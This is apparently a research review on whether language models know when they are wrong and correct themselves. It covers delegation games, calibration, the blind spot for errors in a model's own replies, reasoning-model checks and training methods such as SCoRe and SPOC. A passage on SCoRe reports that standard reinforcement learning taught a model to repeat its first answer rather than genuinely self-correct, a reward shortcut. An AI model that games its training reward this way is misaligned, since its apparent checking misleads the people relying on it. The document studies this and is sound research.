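In the Delegate Game, a model first saw how a simulated teammate had done on similar questions. It then answered each new question itself or passed it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible between them. If the model and its teammate could each get half of the questions right, a model that knew exactly which ones it could answer would keep those and delegate the rest. The team would then get 75% right, compared with no better than 50% if the model delegated at random.

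Ackerman had already tested the models on the same science and general-fact questions, so the study could check whether they delegated the ones they had got wrong. Because the models might also have delegated questions that merely looked hard, the analysis controlled for features such as topic and length and, for some models, the models' own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

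Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the relationship was weak, with partial correlations of at most 0.3. Correctness is only a rough guide to a model's confidence, so Ackerman also measured how evenly each model had spread its probability over the multiple-choice options. This predicted delegation better, with correlations of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

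Few models gained anything from their self-knowledge. Of the 17 tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Ackerman found several likely reasons:

- Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record.
- Models often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these.
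- On questions they chose to answer, models gave a different answer from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, so the confidence they had in the game may have differed from what the first test measured.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. It sees a question from the earlier test, with a message that its previous answer was wrong and an instruction to choose a different one. The message doesn't show the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Since any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman also ran a version saying only that the previous response was lost. The score is

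(change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version).

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. A model that could always anticipate its answer would score 1, and the best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also raise its score without anticipating anything, by choosing at random or by picking implausible options. A model that did this wouldn't tend to switch to the option it had ranked second in the first test. Most models did switch to that option, but several also spread their probability more widely in the game, as if they had added noise. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 did better than all the alternative explanations would predict on both sets of questions. Models were also more likely to change answers they had been less sure of, perhaps because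 a small push is enough to change the answer when two options are close.

GPT-4.1 did well at this game, but in the Delegate Game it and OpenAI's other models tended to answer too often. Anticipating an answer and knowing when to trust it therefore seem partly separate abilities.

### People and models compared

Steyvers and Peters describe research in which people and models did the same task. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training can improve both. Their confidence may also come from a similar source. One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how often its answers agree, and a psychological theory proposes that people's confidence reflects how well the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

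Models and people may express doubt differently. Steyvers and Peters note that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. Models also seem reluctant to express uncertainty, perhaps because training rewards the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that sound certain. A model's stated confidence may therefore partly reflect this preference.

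The largest apparent difference between the students and the models is in control. The students' decisions to answer or skip followed their confidence very closely, while the models' decisions to delegate in Ackerman's Delegate Game followed theirs only loosely. Some of this difference comes from the tests. The students rated each answer and then decided whether to give it, whereas the models' confidence came from an earlier test and they also had to judge a teammate. There are no human results for the game to compare with.

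When the students had to answer questions without a list of options, they rated their confidence at 0% for about 29% of their answers, presumably because nothing plausible had come to mind. A language model may often lack this cue, because it always has a most probable next word and can write a fluent answer even when it doesn't know the correct one.

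## Why does the check not start by itself?

Models that leave a planted error in their own reply can often correct the same error in a user's message, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Models may see few corrections in training, treat their own text differently from a user's, have nothing to trigger a check, or stick to what they have already written. Checking also has drawbacks, so it may sometimes be better not to check. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they need different fixes.

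### Few corrections to learn from

After learning to predict text, a chat model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. If the examples never contain a mistake followed by a correction, the model gets no practice at correcting itself partway through an answer.

Tsui counted correction markers, such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However", in eight fine-tuning datasets. In five datasets of ordinary answers, the median example had none, and about 95% of examples had at most one. In two large sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, which exaggerates the difference, and "However" doesn't always introduce a correction. Still, a median of zero means the typical ordinary answer shows no correction.

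To test whether this matters, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76.0%. These are its accuracies before and after:

| Planted error | In its reply, before | In its reply, after | In user's message, before | In user's message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 14% | 62% | 80% | 68% |
| Grade-school problems | 2% | 36% | 65% | 56% |
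| Harder problems | 2% | 23% | 18% | 30% |

More than 98% of the traces were about subjects other than mathematics, so Llama probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Most of the change reflects better self-correction, but the 76% figure slightly overstates it. On the first two sets, Llama also became worse at correcting users' errors, which shrinks the blind spot even if self-correction does not improve. If its accuracy on users' grade-school errors had stayed at 65%, its blind spot on that set would have been 44% instead of 35%.

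Training a model on text that follows its own mistakes doesn't always teach it to correct them. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a solution and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each next token. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) points out that once the student has made a mistake, the teacher is also continuing from wrong text, so its guidance may reinforce the mistake. In the experiments, the student came to match the teacher more closely while its accuracy on new problems fell.

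### Whose error is it?

The markers in a chat template could also affect whether a model corrects an error, by showing who wrote it. Tsui looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by recording their activations at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. The average difference over N errors is

d = (1/N) Σ (h_reply − h_user),

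where h is the list of activations at one layer. Suppose one activation averages 5 when the error is in the reply and 2 when it is in the user's message. Its entry in d is 3, and subtracting d once turns 5 into 2, as if the user had written the error.

Tsui then subtracted multiples of d from the models' activations while they processed errors in their own replies. Without this change, Llama reached the right answer on 1.9% of the grade-school problems, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. The table shows its accuracy after the change, along with two controls:

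| Multiple of d | Subtracting d | Adding d | Random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Subtracting the same d also helped on the harder problems and, in Llama, on the trivial questions. The models' activations therefore contain something related to role that affects whether the models correct an error.

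It explains only part of the blind spot, though. Subtracting d once should bring the average activation at that token to its user-message state, yet it barely helped. Perhaps the surrounding tokens still showed that the text was Llama's own. Larger multiples helped more, but they pushed the activations further than a change of role normally would. Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions dropped from 49% at a multiple of 3 to 27% at a multiple of 5. It also occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before making a correction, as if its own text had become a user's message.

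Tsui tested this in only two model families, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for others. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found no distinct internal marker for a model's own messages in twelve models. In Tsui's experiment, a text's role changed together with its position in the conversation, so d might partly represent the start of a new turn.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* controlled for position better. It left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning, added an identical copy after it, and asked the model to audit its work. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim 17% of the time without a copy, 23% when the copy was another of its own thoughts, 43% when it was a user's message, and 70% when it was in a block labelled as memory. Position can't explain the difference between 23% and 70%.

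However, the study counted only explicit rejections of the wrong claim. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning it, and changing the role made no significant difference to their final answers. The apparent author may therefore affect whether a model reports an error more than whether the error misleads it. The study always asked for an audit, so it can't show what makes a model check without being asked.

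Telling a model who wrote an answer seems to have less effect. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) presented the same answers as the model's own, as another assistant's, or with no stated author. The label could change how reliable the model rated an answer, slightly favoring its own, but it didn't have the same effect on the model's willingness to correct a wrong answer.

### A missing trigger

A model may be able to check its work but lack anything to start the check. Tsui tested this by adding a single word after the planted error in the model's reply. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 open models:

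| Added word | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

The prompt "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's.

"Wait" seems to work almost independently of the change of role, at least at the layer Tsui measured. Subtracting d makes a model treat its own text as a user's, and "Wait" moved the model's activations only 9% as far in that direction in Llama and 1% as far in Qwen. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that words like "Wait" tend to come before a reconsideration, so writing one makes a reconsideration the likely continuation.

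*The Self-Correction Illusion* disputes the importance of "Wait", because adding it to a user's message didn't help. For example, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 57% of the wrong claims with "Wait" and 60% without it. This result is compatible with Tsui's, because the user's message and the request for an audit had already given the model reasons to check. Tsui added "Wait" to replies where nothing else prompted a check.

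"Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. Tsui added it only to replies that contained an error, so the results don't show how often it would make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. They are strong evidence that a cue can activate an ability the models already have, but not that adding the cue to every reply would make them more accurate.

Something other than an error can trigger a check. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models trained on a mixture of direct solutions and solutions with backtracking. Starting the reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, longer responses and better results in mathematics. The model writes these words before it has made any mistake, so they seem to select a style of reasoning that includes checks.

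### Sticking to earlier text

The wrong text a model has already written may steer it away from checking, even if a check would find the error. In an early study of this, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had met two conditions, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

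These questions take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 wasn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. Asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it said no. Shown the false claims in new conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%.

Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which the model makes further false claims to stay consistent with its first one. Asking the models to think step by step before answering made them much more accurate, which fits this account. But in about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

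The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a model's commitment to its earlier text. In the new conversation, the models couldn't see their earlier answer, but they were also asked directly about the claim, so the question alone might have led them to reject it. The experiment also tested only false claims, so a model inclined to reject any claim would have scored well.

Later studies give better evidence that mistakes in a text lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) put errors into a model's record of its earlier turns on a long task. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models were also affected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) showed seven open models wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions before they answered. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake they had seen. This happened with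 users' mistakes as well as the assistant's, so a model can repeat an error it hasn't previously stated itself. Seeing an answer also made the models more confident, even when the answer was wrong.

A model can recognise a mistake and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Some models recovered once they had correctly judged the draft wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft.

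Deleting the wrong text doesn't always help, so the text isn't the only problem. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent tried again after a failed step was deleted from its record. The agent was especially likely to repeat the failed step, and its success rate didn't rise. A record of failure can mislead a model, but it can also be the model's only information about what not to try again.

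A model can also commit to a wrong answer before there is any wrong text to follow. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models at the point where they settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of their false outputs, the correct answer had a probability of at least 20%. A probability of 20% is far from certainty, but it might be enough to justify checking the answer.

### Learning when to check

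A skill that rarely appears in writing is hard to learn from writing. Almost every sentence demonstrates grammar, and much text demonstrates reasoning, but little text shows someone deciding that their reasoning needs checking. Writers usually remove their false starts before anyone reads them. Experienced people also make such decisions so automatically that they may not notice them, let alone write them down.

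On this argument, a model could learn from textbooks and worked solutions how to check its work, but not when to. The text may show "Wait, that can't be right" followed by a correction, but not the vague unease that made the writer stop. Tsui makes the related point that people who write and rate example answers for fine-tuning prefer polished ones without mistakes.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with the base models they came from, to separate how to reason from when to do so. They had a base model write the text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to select a type of reasoning, such as verifying a result or backtracking, and pushed the base model's activations towards it.

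For models trained only by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the reasoning model's advantage on mathematics problems and changed only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For models fine-tuned to imitate another model's reasoning, it recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation teaches new ones.

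The 76% supports the argument about timing, but it covers reasoning in general, not just checking. The researchers also trained the pushes to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the pushes may have supplied some of the skill as well as the timing. Base models also differ in what they pick up from text. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning helps base models that already verify and backtrack, but models without these behaviors struggle to benefit from it.

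### The cost of checking

Some unprompted checks wouldn't be worth making, because false alarms can outnumber the errors caught when most steps are right. Checking also takes tokens. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that reasoning models, which backtrack and express uncertainty more often, averaged 27.6 sentences per task, compared with 14.4 for other models. Not all of the extra length was checking, but a model that re-examined everything would be slower and more expensive to run.

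Checking takes computation, which is a good reason to do it selectively, but this doesn't explain the failures well. Checking whether 1 + 1 is 3 takes almost no computation, yet many models let the error stand. Models also don't reliably reserve their checks for cases where checking helps. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* found that, by default, models backtracked too much on simple factual questions, where it made them less accurate, and too little on unusual arithmetic, such as adding 6 and 3 in base 7, where it would have helped.

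### Inactive ability or failed detection?

Tsui concludes that models have the ability to correct themselves but don't activate it. The models Theron tested stayed almost fully confident as they made their first mistakes, so Theron concludes that they fail to detect errors while generating. A trigger could help if the ability is only inactive, but it would be of little use to a model that can't tell its wrong steps from its right ones.

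Tsui's main experiments used planted errors, while Theron studied errors the models had made themselves. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

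The researchers then had the models continue from new inserted errors and from natural ones. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. These are the shares that the models recognised in three of the comparisons:

| Model and task | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
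| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The inserted multiplication errors were realistic in kind. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 of them for each of 100 natural errors, and these reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The location of the errors is probably what matters. An inserted error can fall on any step, including many that the model would get right, whereas natural errors occur where the model's own calculation goes wrong.

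When a model repeats a calculation it got wrong, it may only confirm the mistake. In Wu and colleagues' multiplication experiment, Qwen recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake.

The difference between planted errors and a model's own errors could reconcile Tsui and Theron. A model often has the information it needs to catch a planted error but lacks a trigger to check, while it may have no usable signal that it has made an error of its own. Tsui's results on natural errors are consistent with this, since small models corrected at most about a tenth of their own errors when a user presented them. Tsui's fine-tuning experiment tested only planted errors, so it doesn't show that the model became much better at catching its own.

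The division isn't clean, because models can easily recognise some of their own errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of the false claims they had made to justify a hasty answer. Those claims apparently came from having to support the answer, not from an inability to do the arithmetic. Theron's models had also solved the same problems on other attempts, so at least some of their mistakes probably didn't come from lasting gaps in knowledge.

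Theron leaves open why detection failed. The models may have been biased toward the text they had just written, unable to judge the steps, or unable to turn an internal signal into a percentage. Phi-4, the largest of the four models, did no better than the smaller ones, but that doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

As a control, Theron proposes showing a model its own solution up to the first wrong step, with the ratings removed, and asking it in a new prompt whether the work is correct. If the model recognised errors in steps it had rated as nearly certain while writing, it would have had the ability to catch them and failed to use it. If it still missed them, it probably couldn't judge those steps. The test would also need correct solutions, to measure false alarms, and planted errors at the same steps, to measure how much it matters that the model made the original errors itself.

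A "production deficiency" is when children can use a helpful strategy but don't use it unasked. The term fits some of these failures better than others. It fits most planted errors, because a single "Wait" often gets the model to correct them. It also fits snowballed claims fairly well, because a direct question exposes many of them.

Theron's results are closer to a mediational deficiency, in which using a strategy brings no benefit. Llama readily backtracked when told to, but it often failed to fix the wrong steps and abandoned some sound ones. The match is not exact, because backtracking did help somewhat on the wrong steps.

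## Have reasoning models learned to check themselves?

Reasoning models write "Wait" and "let me check" without anyone inserting the words. They correct planted errors far more often than ordinary chat models do, but most of the checks in their normal solutions don't change anything.

### How rewarding right answers can reward checking

In a simple form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes many solutions to each problem. Software gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, whether or not the solution includes any checking. Training then makes the text of the rewarded solutions more likely.

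Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the pencil problem and wrongly writes 16 × 24 = 364 in 40 of them. In 30 of those 40, it continues and gives the wrong answer, 214. In the other ten, it happens to write "Wait", and six of those end with the correct answer, 234. Writing "Wait" after the error leads to a reward 60% of the time, while continuing never does, so training makes "Wait" more likely at that point.

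Reinforcement learning can increase self-checking only if the model already writes checks occasionally and some of them succeed. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as scaling up reflection that pretrained models already show sporadically.

The same reward does little to discourage useless checks. A right answer earns a reward of 1 whether the model stops there or rechecks its work three more times. Unless training also penalises length, useless checks can become common along with useful ones.

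### Planted errors in reasoning models

Tsui found that reasoning models have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one, meaning that they do better when the error is in their own reply than when it is in the user's message. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, averaged over the three sets of planted errors:

| Ordinary model | Reasoning version | Ordinary | Ordinary, with "Wait" added | Reasoning |
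|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | Same model, reasoning on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Same model, reasoning on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | Same model, reasoning on | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The Qwen3 rows compare results for the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. Qwen3-32B corrects almost nothing with it off and almost everything with it on, so the model has the ability in both modes. Tsui suggests that the chat template makes the model respond in one of two distinct styles.

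When prompted with "Wait", most ordinary models match their reasoning versions at correcting errors, but reasoning models produce such cues without prompting. For several reasoning models, a correction marker was the most common first word after a planted error.

A model can also learn to check itself by imitation. DeepSeek trained two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces containing corrections. The 70-billion-parameter model had a blind spot of −3% on grade-school problems and −5% on harder ones. The 8-billion-parameter model also did well on the harder problems, but still had a blind spot of 49% on trivial questions.

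These results are good evidence that reasoning models check their work without being asked. They provide less evidence about how well the checks work on a model's own errors, which are harder to catch than planted ones.

### Most checks confirm

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, covering five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every place where a solution reached a possible final answer. Human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

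Kang and colleagues defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

However, this method starts counting at the first complete answer. If a model writes 364 in an intermediate step, corrects it to 384 and then reaches the answer 234, the correction counts as part of a successful first try. The study therefore shows that little changes after the first answer, not that checking contributes little overall.

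Long and colleagues looked at checks throughout the solution. They had GPT-5 label each step in four reasoning models' solutions to four sets of mathematics problems. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total. In "rethinks" the model changed its approach, and in "rechecks" it checked an earlier result. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed that result. The other 5% to 15% is well above the correction rate that Kang and colleagues found, as we would expect if models fix many of their mistakes before they reach an answer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions.

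Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the double-checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after their first answers. R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones.

### A poor monitor, or few errors left?

A low correction rate can mean that a model misses its errors or that it has few to find. If two models each check 1,000 steps and correct 50, 95% of each model's checks change nothing. But one model may have made only 50 errors and caught them all, while the other made 250 and missed 200. Kang and colleagues count a reflection as confirmatory even when it repeats a wrong answer, so their 90% figure includes both correct confirmations and missed errors.

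On easy problems there may be little left to correct. The best models solve more than 95% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But on the two hardest sets that Kang and colleagues used, models typically get between 30% and 80% right, so at least a fifth of their answers are still wrong after checking. Corrections were rare there too. The models mostly seem to miss their errors on these hard problems, because if they were noticing errors and failing to fix them, we would expect many changes from one wrong answer to another, and those were also uncommon.

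The models can correct some of those errors when prompted. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the text off after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models then solved 43 of the 62. This resembles a production deficiency, but all 62 answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would make the models change a right answer to a wrong one. The models might also have solved some of the problems just by trying again, without diagnosing the error.

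The checks also seem poorly targeted. Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues found more reflection on easier problems. Long and colleagues also built a filter that skipped a recheck when similar past rechecks had rarely found anything, which saved up to 20.3% of the tokens with about the same accuracy. Many rechecks were therefore unnecessary, but that would also be true of a good monitor with few errors to find.

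To settle whether reasoning models have learned to check themselves, researchers would need to record whether each step was right, whether the model checked it, what the check concluded and whether any repair worked. They could then see whether models check wrong steps more often than right ones, and calculate the detection and false-alarm rates. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses a similar design for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands. Annotators label the checks an agent makes after its first complete solution. They don't know whether that solution is correct, which an official grader tests separately.

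### Training a second attempt

Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't guarantee that it learns to correct its mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems, told it there might be an error, and asked it to try again. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Standard reinforcement learning improved both attempts but didn't make the second better relative to the first. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which can earn as much reward on the training problems as learning to make corrections.

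Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards right second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to the original model's. The model therefore keeps making its usual errors and can earn more only by fixing them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, fixing an answer earns a bonus of 2, spoiling one costs 2, and leaving it right or wrong earns nothing.

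A wrong attempt followed by a right one would then earn 3 in total, while two right attempts would earn 2. This could reward a model for starting with a wrong answer, but first attempts improved to 60.0% and second attempts reached 64.4%. Second attempts reached 62.6% without the bonus and 61.4% without the first stage.

Most of this improvement in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 points of that 15.6-point difference, and fixing more wrong answers accounted for only 1.2. On programming problems, a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro model did learn to fix more wrong answers, correcting 15.2% of all the problems on its second attempt, compared with 7.9% before training.

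Models trained with SCoRe still need an instruction to make a second attempt. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed that instruction in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*. With their method, SPOC, a model writes a solution, gives a yes-or-no verdict on it, and tries again only if the verdict is no, all in one response. They first fine-tuned each model on examples made from its own correct and incorrect solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward both correct solutions and correct verdicts.

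Both teams tested their methods on 500 problems from the same collection, although with different models:

| Model and training | What prompts the check | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, untrained | An instruction | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, SCoRe | An instruction | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPOC | Nothing outside the model | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, SPOC | Nothing outside the model | 77.0% | 77.4% |
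| Llama-3.3-70B, SPOC | Nothing outside the model | 77.8% | 77.8% |

SPOC raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 8.8 points, but 6.8 of these came from better first solutions. For Llama-3.1-70B, better first solutions accounted for 11.2 of the 11.6 points gained. The 70B model got about 115 of the 500 problems wrong on its first attempt but retried only eight of them, along with ten it had got right. Five retries fixed an answer and three spoiled one. Zhao and colleagues point out that larger models tend to get the first solution right, leaving less to correct, but these counts suggest that this isn't the main reason correction added so little. The model's verdicts on its solutions were 80% accurate, while calling every first solution correct would have been 77% accurate.

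The results for stronger starting models are also hard to interpret. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.6% before SPOC training and 87.2% after the best version of it. But the same model scored 88.9% without SPOC when Zhao and colleagues used R1's own chat format, so the training may mostly have made up for an unfamiliar format.

Kang and colleagues also found that training on checks mainly improves first answers. They made six sets of training solutions, all with the same total number of tokens, by cutting reasoning traces off at the first through the sixth candidate answer. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on traces with six candidates than after training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces helped because they show several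 routes to the same answer.

How a model checks its answer may matter too. *S²R* (2025), which also trains models to verify and correct their work, distinguishes checking an answer by solving the problem again from checking it without re-solving. In the pencil problem, a model could do the second by dividing 364 by 24 and seeing that the result isn't 16. A check that uses a different method should be less likely to repeat the original mistake.

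### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One possible reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If a model is right 60% of the time and always says 100%, its average penalty is 0.40. If it always says 60%, the penalty falls to 0.24. If it can tell that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%, and says so, the penalty falls to 0.15. The reward therefore encourages discrimination as well as calibration.

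Training a model to rate its confidence doesn't directly encourage it to find its mistakes, since it can base the rating on how hard the problem seems without checking its answer. The training also requires the rating, so a model could learn to rate its confidence very accurately and still not use the ratings to decide when to recheck its work.

### Why inserted errors make poor lessons

If models could learn self-correction from solutions with errors inserted into them, they might not need reinforcement learning, which is expensive. Wu and colleagues took this idea from self-driving cars. One driving system, trained only on correct driving, drifted until it straddled the lane boundary and couldn't recover. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

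The same approach did little for the three small language models. Training on inserted errors raised their accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. Checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain the failure.

In the paper, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between inserted errors and errors models make themselves. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with errors a model had made itself, but earlier in its training. As fine-tuning went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model keeps practising on its latest mistakes.

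### When an unreliable check still helps

A check doesn't have to be very accurate to improve a solution. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simplified setting in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. In that setting, a model proposes and judges versions of a step until it accepts one, then moves on to the next step. If it accepts even one wrong step, the final answer is wrong.

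Let p be the chance that a proposed step is right, f the chance of rejecting a right step (a false alarm), and m the chance of accepting a wrong one (a miss). On each try, the model accepts a right step with probability p(1 − f) and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)m. The step it eventually accepts is therefore right with probability

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m).

This is higher than p exactly when f + m < 1. Since 1 − m is the detection rate, the model only has to reject a larger share of wrong steps than of right ones.

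For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time and doesn't check its work solves a ten-step problem about 35% of the time. If it rejects and retries half of its wrong steps and a tenth of its right ones, about 94% of the steps it accepts are right, and it solves the problem about 55% of the time.

The limit on false alarms is much looser here than in the earlier formula for revising answers, because the model also judges each replacement and can keep trying. A false alarm mostly wastes time. The proof assumes that the model has unlimited attempts and that each new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. Real models often repeat the same mistake, as Qwen did when Wu and colleagues trained it to correct its multiplication. Repeated attempts then just give the model more chances to accept the error.

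Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Llama-3.1-70B retried about 7% of its wrong solutions and 3% of its right ones, so it chose what to retry better than chance, but it gained only 0.4 points.

Yu and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Learning to judge steps helped the models learn to produce them, much as SPOC improved first solutions. Reinforcement learning then made checks more frequent and raised accuracy on problems like those in training, but it didn't reliably make the checks more accurate. If the same is true of large reasoning models, how often a model checks its work is poor evidence of how accurate its checks are.

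### People and models thinking aloud

When people make mistakes, their reasoning often shows it. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud with 450 reasoning traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems, which ranged from well-defined story problems to open-ended case analyses. GPT-4.1 scored every transcript for 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, backtracking and self-awareness. Self-awareness here means assessing what one knows and whether one can solve the problem.

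The models used nearly all of the elements that people used. But when people failed, their reasoning was less coherent and showed more self-awareness, while the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when they failed. The models also monitored themselves less than people did on open-ended problems. A reader could therefore get some warning of failure from a person's reasoning that they would not get from a model's.

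More self-awareness in failed attempts doesn't mean that people caught their errors, since someone who says "I have no idea how to do this" would also score highly. Speech is less orderly than writing, and having to talk may have changed how people monitored themselves. The results are therefore better evidence that failed attempts look different in people and models than that people monitor themselves better.

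Li and colleagues also gave models instructions based on the structure of successful attempts, which raised the strongest models' accuracy on open-ended problems by 9.7 points but made weaker models less accurate. The strongest models could evidently use a better approach than the one they chose on their own, while the weaker ones either couldn't follow it or didn't benefit from it.

### Do agents test their work unasked?

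An agent that writes software can run it and see whether it works. The result comes from outside the model, so this isn't intrinsic self-correction, but the agent still has to decide to run a test and choose one that would expose an error.

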